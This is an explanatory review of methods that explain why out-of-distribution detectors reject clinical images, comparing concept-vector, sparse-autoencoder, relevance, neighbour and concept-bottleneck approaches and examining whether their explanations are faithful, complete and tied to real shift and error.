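# Testing explanations of out-of-distribution rejections in clinical imaging against real shift and real error

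## What an explained rejection claims

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to identify inputs unlike the data a model was trained on. A network that reads mammograms well on one manufacturer's machine may read them badly on another's, and its confidence scores may be just as high when it is wrong. Developers therefore pair the network with a detector that withholds the network's output when an image looks unfamiliar. A bare "rejected" gives a radiologist little to act on, so some methods, including the one in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-Of-Distribution Detectors* (2022), attach a reason a person can understand, such as low contrast or a missing anatomical landmark. Checking such a reason requires first identifying the claims it contains, and "rejected because contrast is low" contains three.

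### The detector, its score and its threshold

The task model is the network that does the clinical job. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) trained some task models to classify breast ultrasound images as normal, benign or malignant, and others to distinguish moles from other skin lesions. They trained the models only on clean images, then tested them on ultrasound images with written annotations and skin images with rulers beside the lesions.

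The OOD detector assigns each image one number, its score. Here a higher score means "less like the training data"; many papers flip the sign. One common method, maximum softmax probability, uses only the task model's confidence in its top answer. An ultrasound image that the model calls malignant with probability 0.98 is therefore scored as more like the training data than one it calls malignant with probability 0.51. The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's internal activations instead of its answer. If *z* is the image's activation vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training images' activations in one class, the distance to that class is (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ), and the score is the smallest such distance over all classes. The Σ⁻¹ term gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images vary little.

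If the score passes a threshold, the system rejects the image by withholding the task model's output or sending the image to a person. For instance, a skin-lesion photograph with a ruler in it might go to a dermatologist without an automatic diagnosis.

In an invented example, a mammography classifier is trained on images from scanner A, then tested on 1,000 new images from A and 1,000 from scanner B. Scanner B is a held-out site, meaning a hospital, scanner or protocol whose images are used only for testing. The out-of-distribution detector rejects 50 of the images from A and 400 of those from B.

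The usual summary of that detector's performance is the AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. If B images are the positives, it is the probability that a random B image scores higher than a random A image. The counts above do not determine the AUROC, because a detector that rejects 5% of A and 40% of B could have any value from 0.38 to 0.97, depending on how the scores rank the images on each side of the threshold. An AUROC also needs the two groups to be specified, since the same score can be tested on separating scanner B from scanner A or wrong diagnoses from right ones, and the two results can differ substantially.

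The other common summary is the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate. The *true positive rate* is the share of positives that the threshold gets right. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats familiar images as the positives, so the measure is the share of unfamiliar images the detector keeps when the threshold is set to keep 95% of familiar ones, and a lower share is better. In the example, the detector keeps 950 of 1,000 images from A and 600 of 1,000 from B, which gives a false positive rate of 60%.

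Other papers treat the unfamiliar images as the positives, set the threshold to catch 95% of them, and count false alarms among the familiar ones. This would need a different threshold from the one in the example. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes papers for citing each other while switching between the two versions without saying so. A reader who misses the switch can badly misjudge how two detectors compare.

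### What can differ between training and use

Under covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(*X*), changes, but the relation between an image *X* and its label *Y*, P(*Y*|*X*), stays the same. Acquisition shift is covariate shift caused by a different scanner, protocol, stain or processing. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe it by adding an unobserved variable for the patient's true anatomy. In their account, the anatomy stays the same but the machine renders it differently. For example, scanner B might give a flatter picture of the same breast than scanner A would.

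Prevalence shift is a change in how common each label is. Castro and colleagues define it as a change in P(*Y*) with P(*X*|*Y*) fixed, so cancers look the same but become more or less common. Suppose a certain appearance is ten times as likely in a breast with cancer as in one without. Where 1% of the women have cancer, an image with that appearance has about a 9% chance of showing one. In a clinic where 5% have cancer, the chance is about 34%, so P(*Y*|*X*) changes too. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) define prevalence shift with P(*Y*|*X*) held fixed. That does not fit this case, so the definition from Castro and colleagues is the one to use.

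Semantic shift is the appearance of classes or diseases absent from training. For *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical benchmarks for OOD detectors, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition on brain MRI, then tested detectors on scans with stroke lesions, which neither class describes.

According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most researchers mean only semantic shift when they write "out-of-distribution". Under that definition, an ordinary mammogram from scanner B is not OOD. A wider definition that includes covariate shift suits hospitals better, but you still can't tell from the type of shift how much harm to expect. Gutbrod and colleagues cite an example from a review by Hong and colleagues: a classifier trained on X-rays may still work on low-contrast X-rays and will probably fail on CT scans,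 yet both count as covariate shift under a strict taxonomy because the labels have not changed.

### Concepts and where they sit in a network

*Position* (2025), a paper on uses of sparse autoencoders, defines a concept as a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have. Examples include low contrast, a visible nipple and a ruler in the frame. To help explain a detector, a concept also needs a counterpart inside the network, either a direction or a unit whose activity tracks it.

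A concept vector is such a direction. The idea comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). An analyst has to think of a concept first, and then collects images that show it and others that do not, runs both sets through the network, and fits a linear boundary between the two sets of activations. The vector perpendicular to that boundary points towards more of the concept.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. People then look at the features and try to name them. *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) trained one on a mammography model, expanding 2,048 activations into 16,384 possible features. The training penalised reconstruction error and total feature activity, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero. Of the ten features most associated with suspicious calcification,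 seven were strongly active inside the regions that annotators had marked. Another feature tracked a patch of background and stayed active whether or not there was any calcification.

A dictionary can reconstruct activations very well and still contain nothing meaningful. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used 909,873 CT and MRI images and included an untrained network with random weights as a control. Some SAEs explained up to 91.5% of the variance in that network's activations. The control reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.65 on anatomical classification, compared with about 0.91 for the activations of trained networks. Both SAE studies concern models that represent or classify images, and neither explains a detector's rejections.

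### Three claims in one sentence

"Rejected because contrast is low" contains two claims. The cause claim is that low contrast pushed the detector's score over the threshold. The difference claim is that the image's contrast differs from that of the training data. Most people in a clinic will also infer an error claim, that this difference makes the task model wrong, since that would explain why its output was held back.

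The cause claim can be true by itself. One of the 50 rejected images from scanner A might have slightly below-average contrast. If the detector is very sensitive to lower contrast, this small difference could push the score past the threshold. Low contrast would then have caused the rejection, even though that level of contrast is common in the training set and the classifier reads the image correctly.

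Something similar happens with everyday photographs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined pictures from a detector's own training distribution that contain several objects, so more than one label could be correct. Scores based on the task model's uncertainty rose on these pictures and separated them from new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Li and colleagues argue that such scores measure uncertainty about which label applies, while scores like the Mahalanobis distance measure how far an image is from the training data in the network's activations. Neither property is the same as coming from another distribution.

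Now take an image from scanner B whose contrast lies well outside the training range. The classifier copes with it. The detector rejected it, but because of a text label burned into the corner. Here only the difference claim holds. Anthony and Kamnitsas give a sense of how loosely a real difference can be tied to a score: every one of their test photographs with a ruler differed from the training set in an obvious way, and maximum softmax probability separated them from clean photographs with an AUROC of 0.493, no better than chance. (An average like that could still hide rulers pushing the score up on some images and down on others.)

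Even a real difference may not cause the errors that accompany it. In *The silent trial*, a kidney ultrasound model lost accuracy when its developers ran it on new patients without acting on its output. The new patients were younger, a larger share had the obstruction on the right side, and the images looked different. Adding age and side as inputs improved the AUROC slightly but did not change the other measures. Age and side may still have contributed to the errors, since extra inputs may be a poor remedy, but they explained less of the problem than the team had expected.

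The error claim can be true on its own only if it is worded more loosely, as "low contrast makes the task model wrong", because a difference that does not exist can't cause an error. For example, an image from scanner A might have contrast on the low side of normal, so that a small mass fades into the surrounding tissue and the classifier misses it, while the detector rejects the image because of a metal clip. The low contrast causes the error, but it is not unusual and does not affect the detector's score.

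Measured cases usually show a mismatch between only two of the three claims. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested skin-lesion classifiers on photographs with ink marks, which the training images lacked. Purple ink cut accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9, yet most detectors were worse at detecting ink in such colours than red ink, which resembles the lesions. Across ink colours, the loss of accuracy was only weakly correlated with the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC (*r* = 0.39). *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found the opposite mismatch in everyday photographs. All seven detectors it tested rejected significantly more correctly classified images under covariate shift.

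In Anthony and Kamnitsas's breast ultrasound results for one network design, the Mahalanobis distance detected annotated images with an AUROC of 0.771 but wrong diagnoses with an AUROC of 0.527, barely above chance. Maximum softmax probability scored 0.558 on annotated images and 0.663 on wrong diagnoses. Because the Mahalanobis distance was better at finding strange images but worse at finding mistakes, a perfectly accurate explanation of why it rejected an image may have little to do with whether the diagnosis was safe.

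A claim that a classifier is wrong can be true at one operating point and false at another, for the same images and the same network. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, a real counterpart to the invented mammography example, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) fixed a cancer classifier's decision threshold on one make of scanner and ran it on three others. The classifier still ranked cancers above non-cancers on the new machines, but on one of them Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was 0.295. It rose to 0.651 after they realigned the classifier's outputs to the original distribution, using no diagnoses from the new scanner. Much of the loss in performance on that scanner therefore came from a threshold that no longer fitted the outputs.

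### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw a distinction about language models that applies directly to rejections. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its output. For a rejection, the output is the detector's score, so a faithful explanation names what caused that score. Faithfulness therefore concerns only the cause claim, and an explanation can be faithful even if the image is ordinary and the diagnosis is correct.

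An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that learns to write explanations by imitating ones people wrote, so its explanations sound right whatever the model did. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when decisions have serious consequences, as when a judge reads a prediction of reoffending and takes the attached reason for the model's own. A radiologist is in a similar and perhaps more awkward position, because she can see that the rejected mammogram has low contrast. This supports the difference claim, but she could easily feel that it confirms the whole explanation.

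For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. They argue that if people could see how the model worked, nobody would need the explanation. They also rule out scoring explanations against human-provided correct answers, because those reflect what the model *should* have used. The same warning applies to held-out scanners. A record that scanner B produces flatter images is good evidence that the images differ in contrast, but not that the detector responded to contrast. A faithful explanation might well disagree with the record, for example because the detector responded to a text label.

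Finally, Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails, and they think that calling a method "unfaithful" for that reason achieves little. They would rather know how faithful it is, for which models and on which kinds of input. For the 400 rejected images from scanner B, that means finding out how many were really rejected because of low contrast, and what the others have in common.

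## How concept explanations of rejections are produced

A detector computes its score from hundreds or thousands of unnamed activations. To explain a rejection, a method has to find concepts in those activations and connect them to the score. Some methods do this for an existing detector. Others build a new detector that uses concepts in its calculation. This should tie the explanation more closely to the score, although the formulas often allow other factors to affect the score too.

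### Learning concepts for an existing detector

*Concept-based Explanations for Out-Of-Distribution Detectors*, by Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, presents the most fully developed method for existing detectors. The method begins by splitting the task model in two at one of its layers. The first part, φ, turns an image *x* into activations φ(*x*), and the second part, *h*, turns those activations into class probabilities. The activations form a grid, with one vector for each patch of the image.

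Each concept vector *c* has length one. Its score at a patch is the inner product of *c* with the patch's activations, so a patch whose activations point strongly along *c* gets a high score. The concept vectors form the columns of a matrix *C*, and the product φ(*x*)*C* gives every concept's score at every patch. Choi and colleagues used 100 concepts. Training finds the concept vectors without anyone choosing concepts in advance or collecting example images for them, and people then name each concept by looking at the patches that score highest on it.

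Next, a small network *g* estimates the original activations from the concept scores. Each patch has far more activations than there are concepts, so *g* has to infer the information that the scores leave out. The estimated activations then replace the originals when *h* computes class probabilities and when the detector computes its score. For maximum softmax probability, the score is the highest of these class probabilities.

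If this concept-only detector separates familiar from unfamiliar images about as well as the original does, the concepts hold enough information for the job. Detection completeness puts a number on that:

completeness = (AUROC from the concepts − 0.5) / (AUROC of the original detector − 0.5)

The concept-only AUROC is the highest that any choice of *g* can reach. Suppose a detector separates scanner B's mammograms from scanner A's with an AUROC of 0.80, and the concept-only version reaches 0.77. Chance is 0.50, so completeness is (0.77 − 0.50)/(0.80 − 0.50) = 0.90. Completeness can be slightly above 1, because rebuilt activations sometimes separate the two groups better than the originals. Classification completeness is the same ratio for the classifier's accuracy above random guessing.

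A complete set of concepts may still be of little use to a reader if accepted and rejected images have much the same scores. Choi and colleagues therefore add a measure they call concept separability. For each image, they take each concept's largest absolute score over all patches, which gives 100 numbers. Let μₐ be the average of these numbers over the images the detector accepts, μᵣ the average over the images it rejects, and *S* the scatter of the images around their own group's average. Separability is then

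*J* = (μᵣ − μₐ)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (μᵣ − μₐ)

This has the same form as the Mahalanobis distance. It is large when the two averages are far apart compared with the spread inside each group.

Training adjusts *C* and *g* together to maximise

log *p*(*y*) + λ₁*R* − λ₂*N* − λ₃*M* + λ₄*J*

Here *p*(*y*) is the probability that *h* assigns to the correct class from the rebuilt activations, and its log is averaged over the training images. *R* rewards concepts that each pick out similar patches and do not duplicate one another. *N* is the squared error of the rebuilt activations, and *M* is the squared difference between the detector's original score and its score on the rebuilt activations. The λs set the weight of each term. An earlier method by Yeh and colleagues used only log *p*(*y*) and *R*, so it learned concepts for the classifier but not the detector.

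Both *M* and *J* need unfamiliar images during training. Choi and colleagues used 30,000 everyday photographs that contained none of the animals their classifier knew. This requirement is awkward for a hospital, because a scanner whose images are used to learn the concepts cannot also be a held-out site for testing the explanations. Distorted copies of the training images may be good enough, since using them instead of the photographs lowered completeness for one detector only from 0.943 to 0.940.

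The tests used five detectors and a classifier trained on the Animals with Attributes dataset to recognize 50 animal species. ODIN refines maximum softmax probability by rescaling the classifier's outputs and slightly altering the image, and Generalized ODIN is a later variant. Energy combines the raw scores of all the classes into one number. The table gives detection completeness when the unfamiliar images are photographs of places.

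| Detector | Concepts learned for the classifier only | With *N* and *M* added | With *N*, *M* and *J* added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.774 | 0.947 | 0.960 |
| ODIN | 0.742 | 0.951 | 0.973 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.769 | 0.951 | 0.971 |
| Energy | 0.671 | 0.965 | 0.943 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.715 | 0.950 | 0.961 |

The concepts learned for the classifier alone kept nearly all of its accuracy, with a classification completeness of at least 0.977, but lost between a fifth and a third of the detectors' performance. An explanation that uses the classifier's concepts can therefore miss much of what a detector responds to. This is probably the paper's most useful result for people working on medical images, although it comes from photographs of animals.

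Separability has a price. For the Energy detector, adding *J* lowered completeness from 0.965 to 0.943. Giving *J* still more weight also made the concepts harder to name, since fewer patches matched their concept closely enough to serve as examples. (The size of the gain in separability is hard to judge. The paper reports it relative to the classifier-only concepts, which should score zero by that definition, but its table gives them 0.694 for maximum softmax probability.)

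Completeness also depends on which unfamiliar images are used to compute the AUROC. For maximum softmax probability, the classifier-only concepts had a completeness of 0.774 with photographs of places and 0.593 with close-up textures. Concepts with a completeness of 0.90 on scanner B could therefore score much lower on scanner C.

### What completeness and separability leave open

Concepts with high completeness are *sufficient* to reproduce how well the detector separates two sets of images, but the detector may not have responded to them. Suppose nearly every image from scanner B has both low contrast and a text label, and the detector responds only to the label. A concept that tracks contrast could still reach a completeness of perhaps 0.95, because *g* can learn that low contrast goes with a label and reconstruct the label's activations. The explanation would then wrongly name contrast.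 Testing which feature the detector responds to requires changing one without the other, for instance by removing a concept from the activations and recomputing the score.

There is also a mathematical reason why completeness can't be used to identify the right concepts. If the 100 vectors are mixed into 100 new ones in a way that can be undone, the first step of *g* can undo it, so the best achievable AUROC stays the same. For example, "contrast" and "text label" could become "contrast plus half of text label" and "text label minus a third of contrast" with no change in completeness. *R* favours some mixtures over others during training, but completeness depends only on the space that the vectors span, not on the names people give them.

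Completeness compares two AUROCs, so it can also hide disagreement about individual images. Suppose a detector scores every left-breast image from scanner B above every image from scanner A, but ranks B's right-breast images no better than chance. If half the images show each side, its AUROC is 0.75. A concept-only version that ranked the right-breast images perfectly and the left-breast images at chance would also have an AUROC of 0.75, so completeness would be 1 even though the two detectors reject different patients. The *M* term discourages this in training by comparing scores image by image. Someone checking an explained rejection would want that comparison reported too. The score distributions that Choi and colleagues plot are a step towards it, and those for the classifier-only concepts look clearly different from the original detector's.

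Another weakness of separability is that it compares the images the detector accepted with those it rejected, whether or not those decisions were right. That makes sense if the aim is to describe the detector. But suppose the detector wrongly rejects scanner A's images of dense breasts, which are common in the training data and on which the classifier is accurate. A concept for breast density would still get a high score because it separates the two groups. A high separability score is therefore not evidence that the rejected images differ from the training data or that the classifier misclassifies them.

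It is also weak evidence about the cause, because any concept that tends to accompany the real trigger will separate the groups. The *J* term reliably favours concepts that look different between accepted and rejected images on a chart. Choi and colleagues wanted this because it makes the charts easier to read, but it makes explanations more plausible without making them more faithful. They ran no study with human readers, and say that designing one for OOD detectors would be especially hard.

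### From a set of concepts to one rejected image

To find which of the 100 concepts matter most, Choi and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the concepts. The payoff, η, is detection completeness calculated on the images that the classifier assigns to one class, such as dolphins. For a concept *c* among *m* concepts, the Shapley value is

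Σ [η(*T* with *c* added) − η(*T*)] / [*m* × (number of sets the size of *T*)]

The sum runs over every set *T* of the other concepts. It equals the average amount that *c* adds to completeness when the concepts join one at a time in random order. For example, suppose the only two concepts are skin and sea. Skin alone gives a completeness of 0.6, sea alone gives 0.5, and both together give 0.9. Skin adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is 0.5. Sea adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its value is 0.4. The two values add up to the total of 0.9. With 100 concepts, each one can join 2⁹⁹ sets, so any practical calculation must use a sample of them.

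These Shapley values are computed per class, so every rejected image that the classifier labels a dolphin gets the same ranking of concepts. The only image-specific part of the explanation compares the image's concept scores with a profile, the average scores of dolphin images that the detector correctly accepted. A bar chart shows the two side by side for the top-ranked concepts. For the Energy detector, the most important dolphin concepts were ones the researchers named "dolphin-like skin" and "wavy surface of the sea". In their examples, scores were close to the profile for accepted images but not for rejected ones.

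The profile always belongs to the predicted class, which can be wrong. In one example, the classifier misclassified a horse as a collie and the detector rejected the photograph, although horses were in the training data. The chart correctly showed that the image did not match the collie profile, but it would have been more useful to know that the animal was not a collie. The image was also an outlier when the researchers compared it with the horse profile, and they suggested adding more varied horses to the training set. They found that classifier mistakes like this one were the most common reason for the detectors' failures. The same problem would arise if a classifier labeled a benign lesion malignant, since the chart would list the ways the lesion does not look malignant.

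The procedure also does not check whether closing the gap between an image and its profile would bring the image's score back across the threshold. For a mammogram rejected with the reason "low contrast", a method of this type would establish that contrast-related concepts help reproduce the detector's behaviour on a whole class, and that this image has an unusual score for one of them. These findings make low contrast a plausible but untested cause of the rejection.

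### Pushing an image towards its class's concepts

In *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a detector called CAPS (class-conditioned activation perturbations) from SAE features and tested it on medical images. CAPS pushes an image's activations towards the concepts of the predicted class and measures how much the classifier's output changes. The idea is that an ordinary image already contains those concepts, so a further push should have little effect.

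The task models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and summarize the whole image in one vector *z*, the class token. Each feature of an SAE trained on these vectors has its own direction. For each class, CAPS averages every feature's activity over the training images and keeps the 20 features with the highest averages. It then adds their directions and scales the sum to length one to get one concept vector *v* for the class.

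For each new image, CAPS looks up *v* for the predicted class, adds β*v* to *z*, where β sets the strength of the push, and runs the rest of the network. The detector's score, Δℓ, is the resulting rise in the predicted class's logit, the raw output that the network turns into a probability. CAPS rejects the image if Δℓ is above a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar validation images.

A formula shows what this score depends on. After the last layer, the network normalises *z* by subtracting the mean of its entries, μ, and dividing by their standard deviation, σ. It then takes the inner product with the class's weights, *w*. For a small push,

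Δℓ ≈ (β/σ) × [*w*·*v* − (*w*·**1**)(*v*·**1**)/*d* − ((*z* − μ)·*v*)(*w*·(*z* − μ))/(*d*σ²)]

where *d* is the number of entries in *z* and **1** is a vector of ones. The middle term only corrects for the averages of *w* and *v*. The last term is large when the image's activations already point along both the concept vector and the class weights. Since the formula subtracts it, such an image gets a low score.

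For example, let *w* and *v* both have length one and entries that average zero, and let *w*·*v* be 0.6. The middle term disappears, and the last term becomes the cosine between the image's activations and the concepts times the cosine between the activations and the class weights. A familiar image with cosines of 0.7 and 0.7 scores (0.6 − 0.49)β/σ = 0.11β/σ. An unfamiliar image with cosines of 0.2 and 0.5 scores (0.6 − 0.10)β/σ = 0.50β/σ, about four and a half times as high.

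But an image with a cosine of 0.7 for the concepts and only 0.2 for the class weights scores 0.6 − 0.14 = 0.46, almost as much as the unfamiliar image, even though the concepts are as strong in it as in the familiar one. The score also depends on 1/σ, so halving σ doubles it even if the cosines stay the same. A high CAPS score therefore doesn't prove that the class's concepts are missing. In the histopathology data, familiar images typically lined up better with their concept vector than unfamiliar ones, and Chhetri and colleagues saw similar trends in their other two datasets. Missing concepts are therefore a fair guess for the average rejection, but an individual rejection can occur whether or not the concepts are missing.

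As a detector, CAPS did well on two of the three datasets. These are its AUROCs beside those of two familiar methods:

| Images | CAPS | Mahalanobis distance | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans (optical coherence tomography) | 0.9367 | 0.9024 | 0.5181 |
| Histopathology (colorectal tissue) | 0.9528 | 0.9353 | 0.9223 |
| Endoscopy (Kvasir-v2) | 0.7958 | 0.8410 | 0.5099 |

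On histopathology, CAPS only narrowly beat NECO, which reached 0.9467. On endoscopy, it was well behind the Mahalanobis distance, and its results changed noticeably with β and the number of concepts. Chhetri and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the concepts, because the endoscopy dataset has only 800 training images per class. They had already tried to compensate by training the SAE on a much larger endoscopy collection. If they are right, the method will perform poorly on the rarer conditions and in the smaller hospitals where help would be most welcome.

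All three tests used semantic shift, meaning that the unfamiliar images came from classes the task model had not been trained on. The retinal model was trained on normal eyes and eyes with abnormal new blood vessels, and the unfamiliar scans showed diabetic swelling or drusen, which are deposits under the retina. The histopathology model was trained without cancerous epithelium or the tissue around tumours. The endoscopy model was trained on three healthy landmarks, and the detector had to reject five other classes. None of the tests took unfamiliar images from a new scanner, protocol or hospital, so they can't show how CAPS would respond to low contrast.

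The score also does not identify a concept, because CAPS first adds up 20 directions and Δℓ measures the effect of the whole sum. Since the formula is linear in *v*, one could divide the score into 20 parts to see which feature contributed most, but the paper does not report such a breakdown. CAPS also picks the features that are most active in a class without checking whether they are more active there than elsewhere. A feature that responds to something in every image could therefore end up in every class's list, much like the background feature in Nakka's mammography model.

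Chhetri and colleagues asked a clinical expert about the individual features. For each feature, they gathered the validation images that activated it most and added an outlier, an unfamiliar image that the task model had confidently put in the same class although the feature was almost inactive. They asked the expert, who did not know which image was the outlier, to describe what the images had in common and pick out any that did not belong. The expert named things such as the opening of the pylorus, the opening of the appendix and bile or stool staining, and identified the outliers.

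This is good evidence that some SAE features correspond to things a clinician can see, but weaker evidence about rejections. The researchers chose outliers in which the feature was nearly absent, so an expert who could recognise the feature would probably notice it was missing. Images with moderate feature activity would have been a harder test. The researchers also selected the images because the classifier was confidently wrong about them, not for their CAPS scores. Only one expert took part, and the paper doesn't report how many answers were right or wrong.

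Scores from two other SAE-based detectors would be easier to trace to particular features. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the cosine to compare an image's feature activity with the average activity in each familiar class. The cosine is a sum with one term per feature, divided by the lengths of the two vectors, so an analyst can see which expected features are missing and which unexpected ones lengthen the image's vector. Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, also work with the class token. They find that familiar images keep a stable pattern of features for their class and that unfamiliar images disrupt it. Both methods come from general computer vision, and the features that contribute to a score would still need accurate names.

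### Prototypes, relevance and neighbours

A detector can also examine how the task model uses its concepts. A network may detect water in a photograph without using it to recognise a flamingo. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) measure this use with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score of the predicted class and divides it among the neurons that produced it, one layer at a time. Their method, PCX, treats each neuron as a concept and represents each image as a list of these shares, called relevances.

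PCX then fits a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters to the lists from each class. The centre of each cluster is a *prototype*, such as the usual way of recognising flamingos standing in water. A new image's score is its likelihood under the clusters of the predicted class. The explanation is the difference between the image's relevances and those of the nearest prototype. For example, one flamingo had more relevance on "water" than usual and less on "red colour".

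The explanation and the score come from the same list of numbers, but the concept that heads the explanation can differ from the one that lowers the score most. This is because the likelihood accounts for how much each concept normally varies, while the explanation ranks concepts by their simple difference from the prototype. Suppose water is 0.30 above the prototype with a standard deviation of 0.30, and red is 0.10 below it with a standard deviation of 0.02. Water heads the explanation because its difference is larger, but it is only one standard deviation from the prototype, while red is five. If the concepts vary independently, red lowers the log-likelihood 25 times as much as water does. Dreyer and colleagues describe a version of the difference that accounts for this variation, which looks like the better choice for explaining a rejection.

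They also tested faithfulness by setting the concepts most relevant to the nearest prototype to zero and measuring how far the class score fell. Relevances generally did somewhat better on this test than plain activations. But the test only measures effects on the task model's class score. A concept that matters a great deal to the answer "flamingo" can have almost no effect on the likelihood used as the OOD score, so checking whether an explanation of a rejection is faithful would require repeating the test with the detector's score as the outcome.

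With task models trained on a dataset of bird species, PCX detected unrelated photographs with an average AUROC of 0.980, compared with 0.920 for maximum softmax probability and 0.808 for the Mahalanobis distance. For models trained on two more general datasets, Energy did slightly better than PCX. In one failure, PCX accepted a blurry, unrelated photograph as a "Windsor tie", and its explanation showed that the photograph shared a "blur" concept with the tie prototype. Many of the training images of ties were low-resolution, so the model had learned to associate blur with ties. A mammography model could easily learn a similar association from images taken on one hospital's older machine, but PCX's tests included no clinical images.

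*NERO* (Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues, 2025) applies relevance to endoscopy images. It calculates the relevance of every neuron in the task model's second-to-last layer and measures how far the resulting pattern is from the average pattern of the nearest class. It then adds a term for the relevance of the bias, a constant in the final layer that corresponds to nothing in the image. It multiplies the total by the summed activity of the *least* relevant neurons, on the grounds that signs of unfamiliarity may appear there.

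The explanation consists of heatmaps for the four most relevant channels of a familiar class, and omits the bias term and the least relevant neurons. The heatmaps are bright around landmarks in familiar images, and fainter and more diffuse in unfamiliar ones. *NERO* shows them for two pairs of classes, pylorus against polyp and Z-line (where the oesophagus meets the stomach) against ulcerative colitis. A conference reviewer asked why the bias term should help at all, and pointed out that the paper had no comparison without it.

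NERO's detection results are respectable but depend heavily on the task model. On Kvasir-v2 it reached an AUROC of 0.9273 with one transformer, slightly below the Mahalanobis distance at 0.9450. It reached only 0.7658 in the later CAPS comparison, which used the same division into familiar and unfamiliar classes but a different network. The unfamiliar images were again unseen classes, so the difference is not evidence about how NERO handles a change of hospital or scanner.

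STOOD-X directly uses neighbours, a more familiar kind of evidence for most people. In Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera's *STOOD-X methodology* (2025), the detector finds the 500 training images whose activations are closest to those of the new image. It then tests whether the new image is further from these neighbours than they are from their own neighbours, using the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which compares two sets of numbers by rank. The score is the test's *p*-value, which is the chance of seeing distances at least this large if the image belonged with the training data. The paper incorrectly treats it as the likelihood that the image belongs.

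To explain the decision, STOOD-X displays some of the nearest training images, with heatmaps of the features strongest in them. Sevillano-García and colleagues consider this faithful to their detector, and the neighbours do come directly from its calculation. However, shared features explain why an image is close to its neighbours. In one of the two examples they discuss, the task model classified a stone as a fox, and STOOD-X gave the image a score of 2%. One of the highlighted features was the stones in the background, which also appeared in the neighbouring fox pictures. This can help a developer understand the task model, but a feature the image shares with the training data is an odd reason to reject it. The detector's benchmarks were everyday photographs, and no one tested the explanations beyond the two examples.

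### Building the decision out of named concepts

A concept bottleneck model avoids much of this guesswork by making the network first predict a list of named concepts, then base its decision on that list alone. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to detecting scratches, holes and other defects in factory inspection. Its system, CONVAD, predicts a strength *ĉ* for each concept, multiplies it by a learned weight *w*, and adds up the results to get an anomaly score. Each concept contributes exactly *w* × *ĉ* to the score, and the explanation lists the largest contributions.

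CONVAD's concept branch calculates its score arithmetically from the concept units. CONVAD also has a visual branch that compares two networks' activations and produces a heatmap, and either branch can reject an image by itself. The concept branch drove the final decision for 88% to 91% of images. For the rest, the listed concepts are not the reason for the outcome.

The concept names in an explanation are less certain than the calculated contributions to the score. A vision-language model wrote the list of concepts and labelled the training images with them, and its labels agreed with a person's 91.3% of the time on a sample of 400 images. CONVAD then learned the concepts from those labels. Its average AUROC for recognising individual concepts was 0.86 when real defects were available for training and 0.73 when only synthetic defects were. A unit labelled "hole" might therefore respond partly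 to dark patches, in which case its calculated contribution to the score would be correct but attributing that contribution to a hole would be wrong.

Stropeni and colleagues also ran a user study, which is rare in this field, and collected 582 responses from 32 people who were shown predictions with explanations. They counted an explanation as effective if the person found it at least partly helpful and correctly judged whether the prediction was right. Explanations were effective in 73.5% of responses for CONVAD and 60.7% for a system that writes explanations with a vision-language model. CONVAD's explanations persuaded people of something false in 3.1% of responses, against 11.7% for the other system. These figures measure how well people could check a prediction about a manufactured object, often by looking at the object.

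To use this approach, a hospital would need a list of concepts and examples of each, including abnormal ones. Without real defects to train on, CONVAD's AUROC for detecting defective objects fell from 0.96 to 0.81, below several systems that offer no concepts. A hospital could probably collect examples of low contrast, text labels and metal clips. It would have more trouble collecting examples of a change nobody had anticipated, such as an artefact from a scanner's new software. The concept branch could only describe that artefact using concepts already on its list, so it might report "low contrast" because that was the nearest one.

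## Whether concept readings stay valid on rejected images

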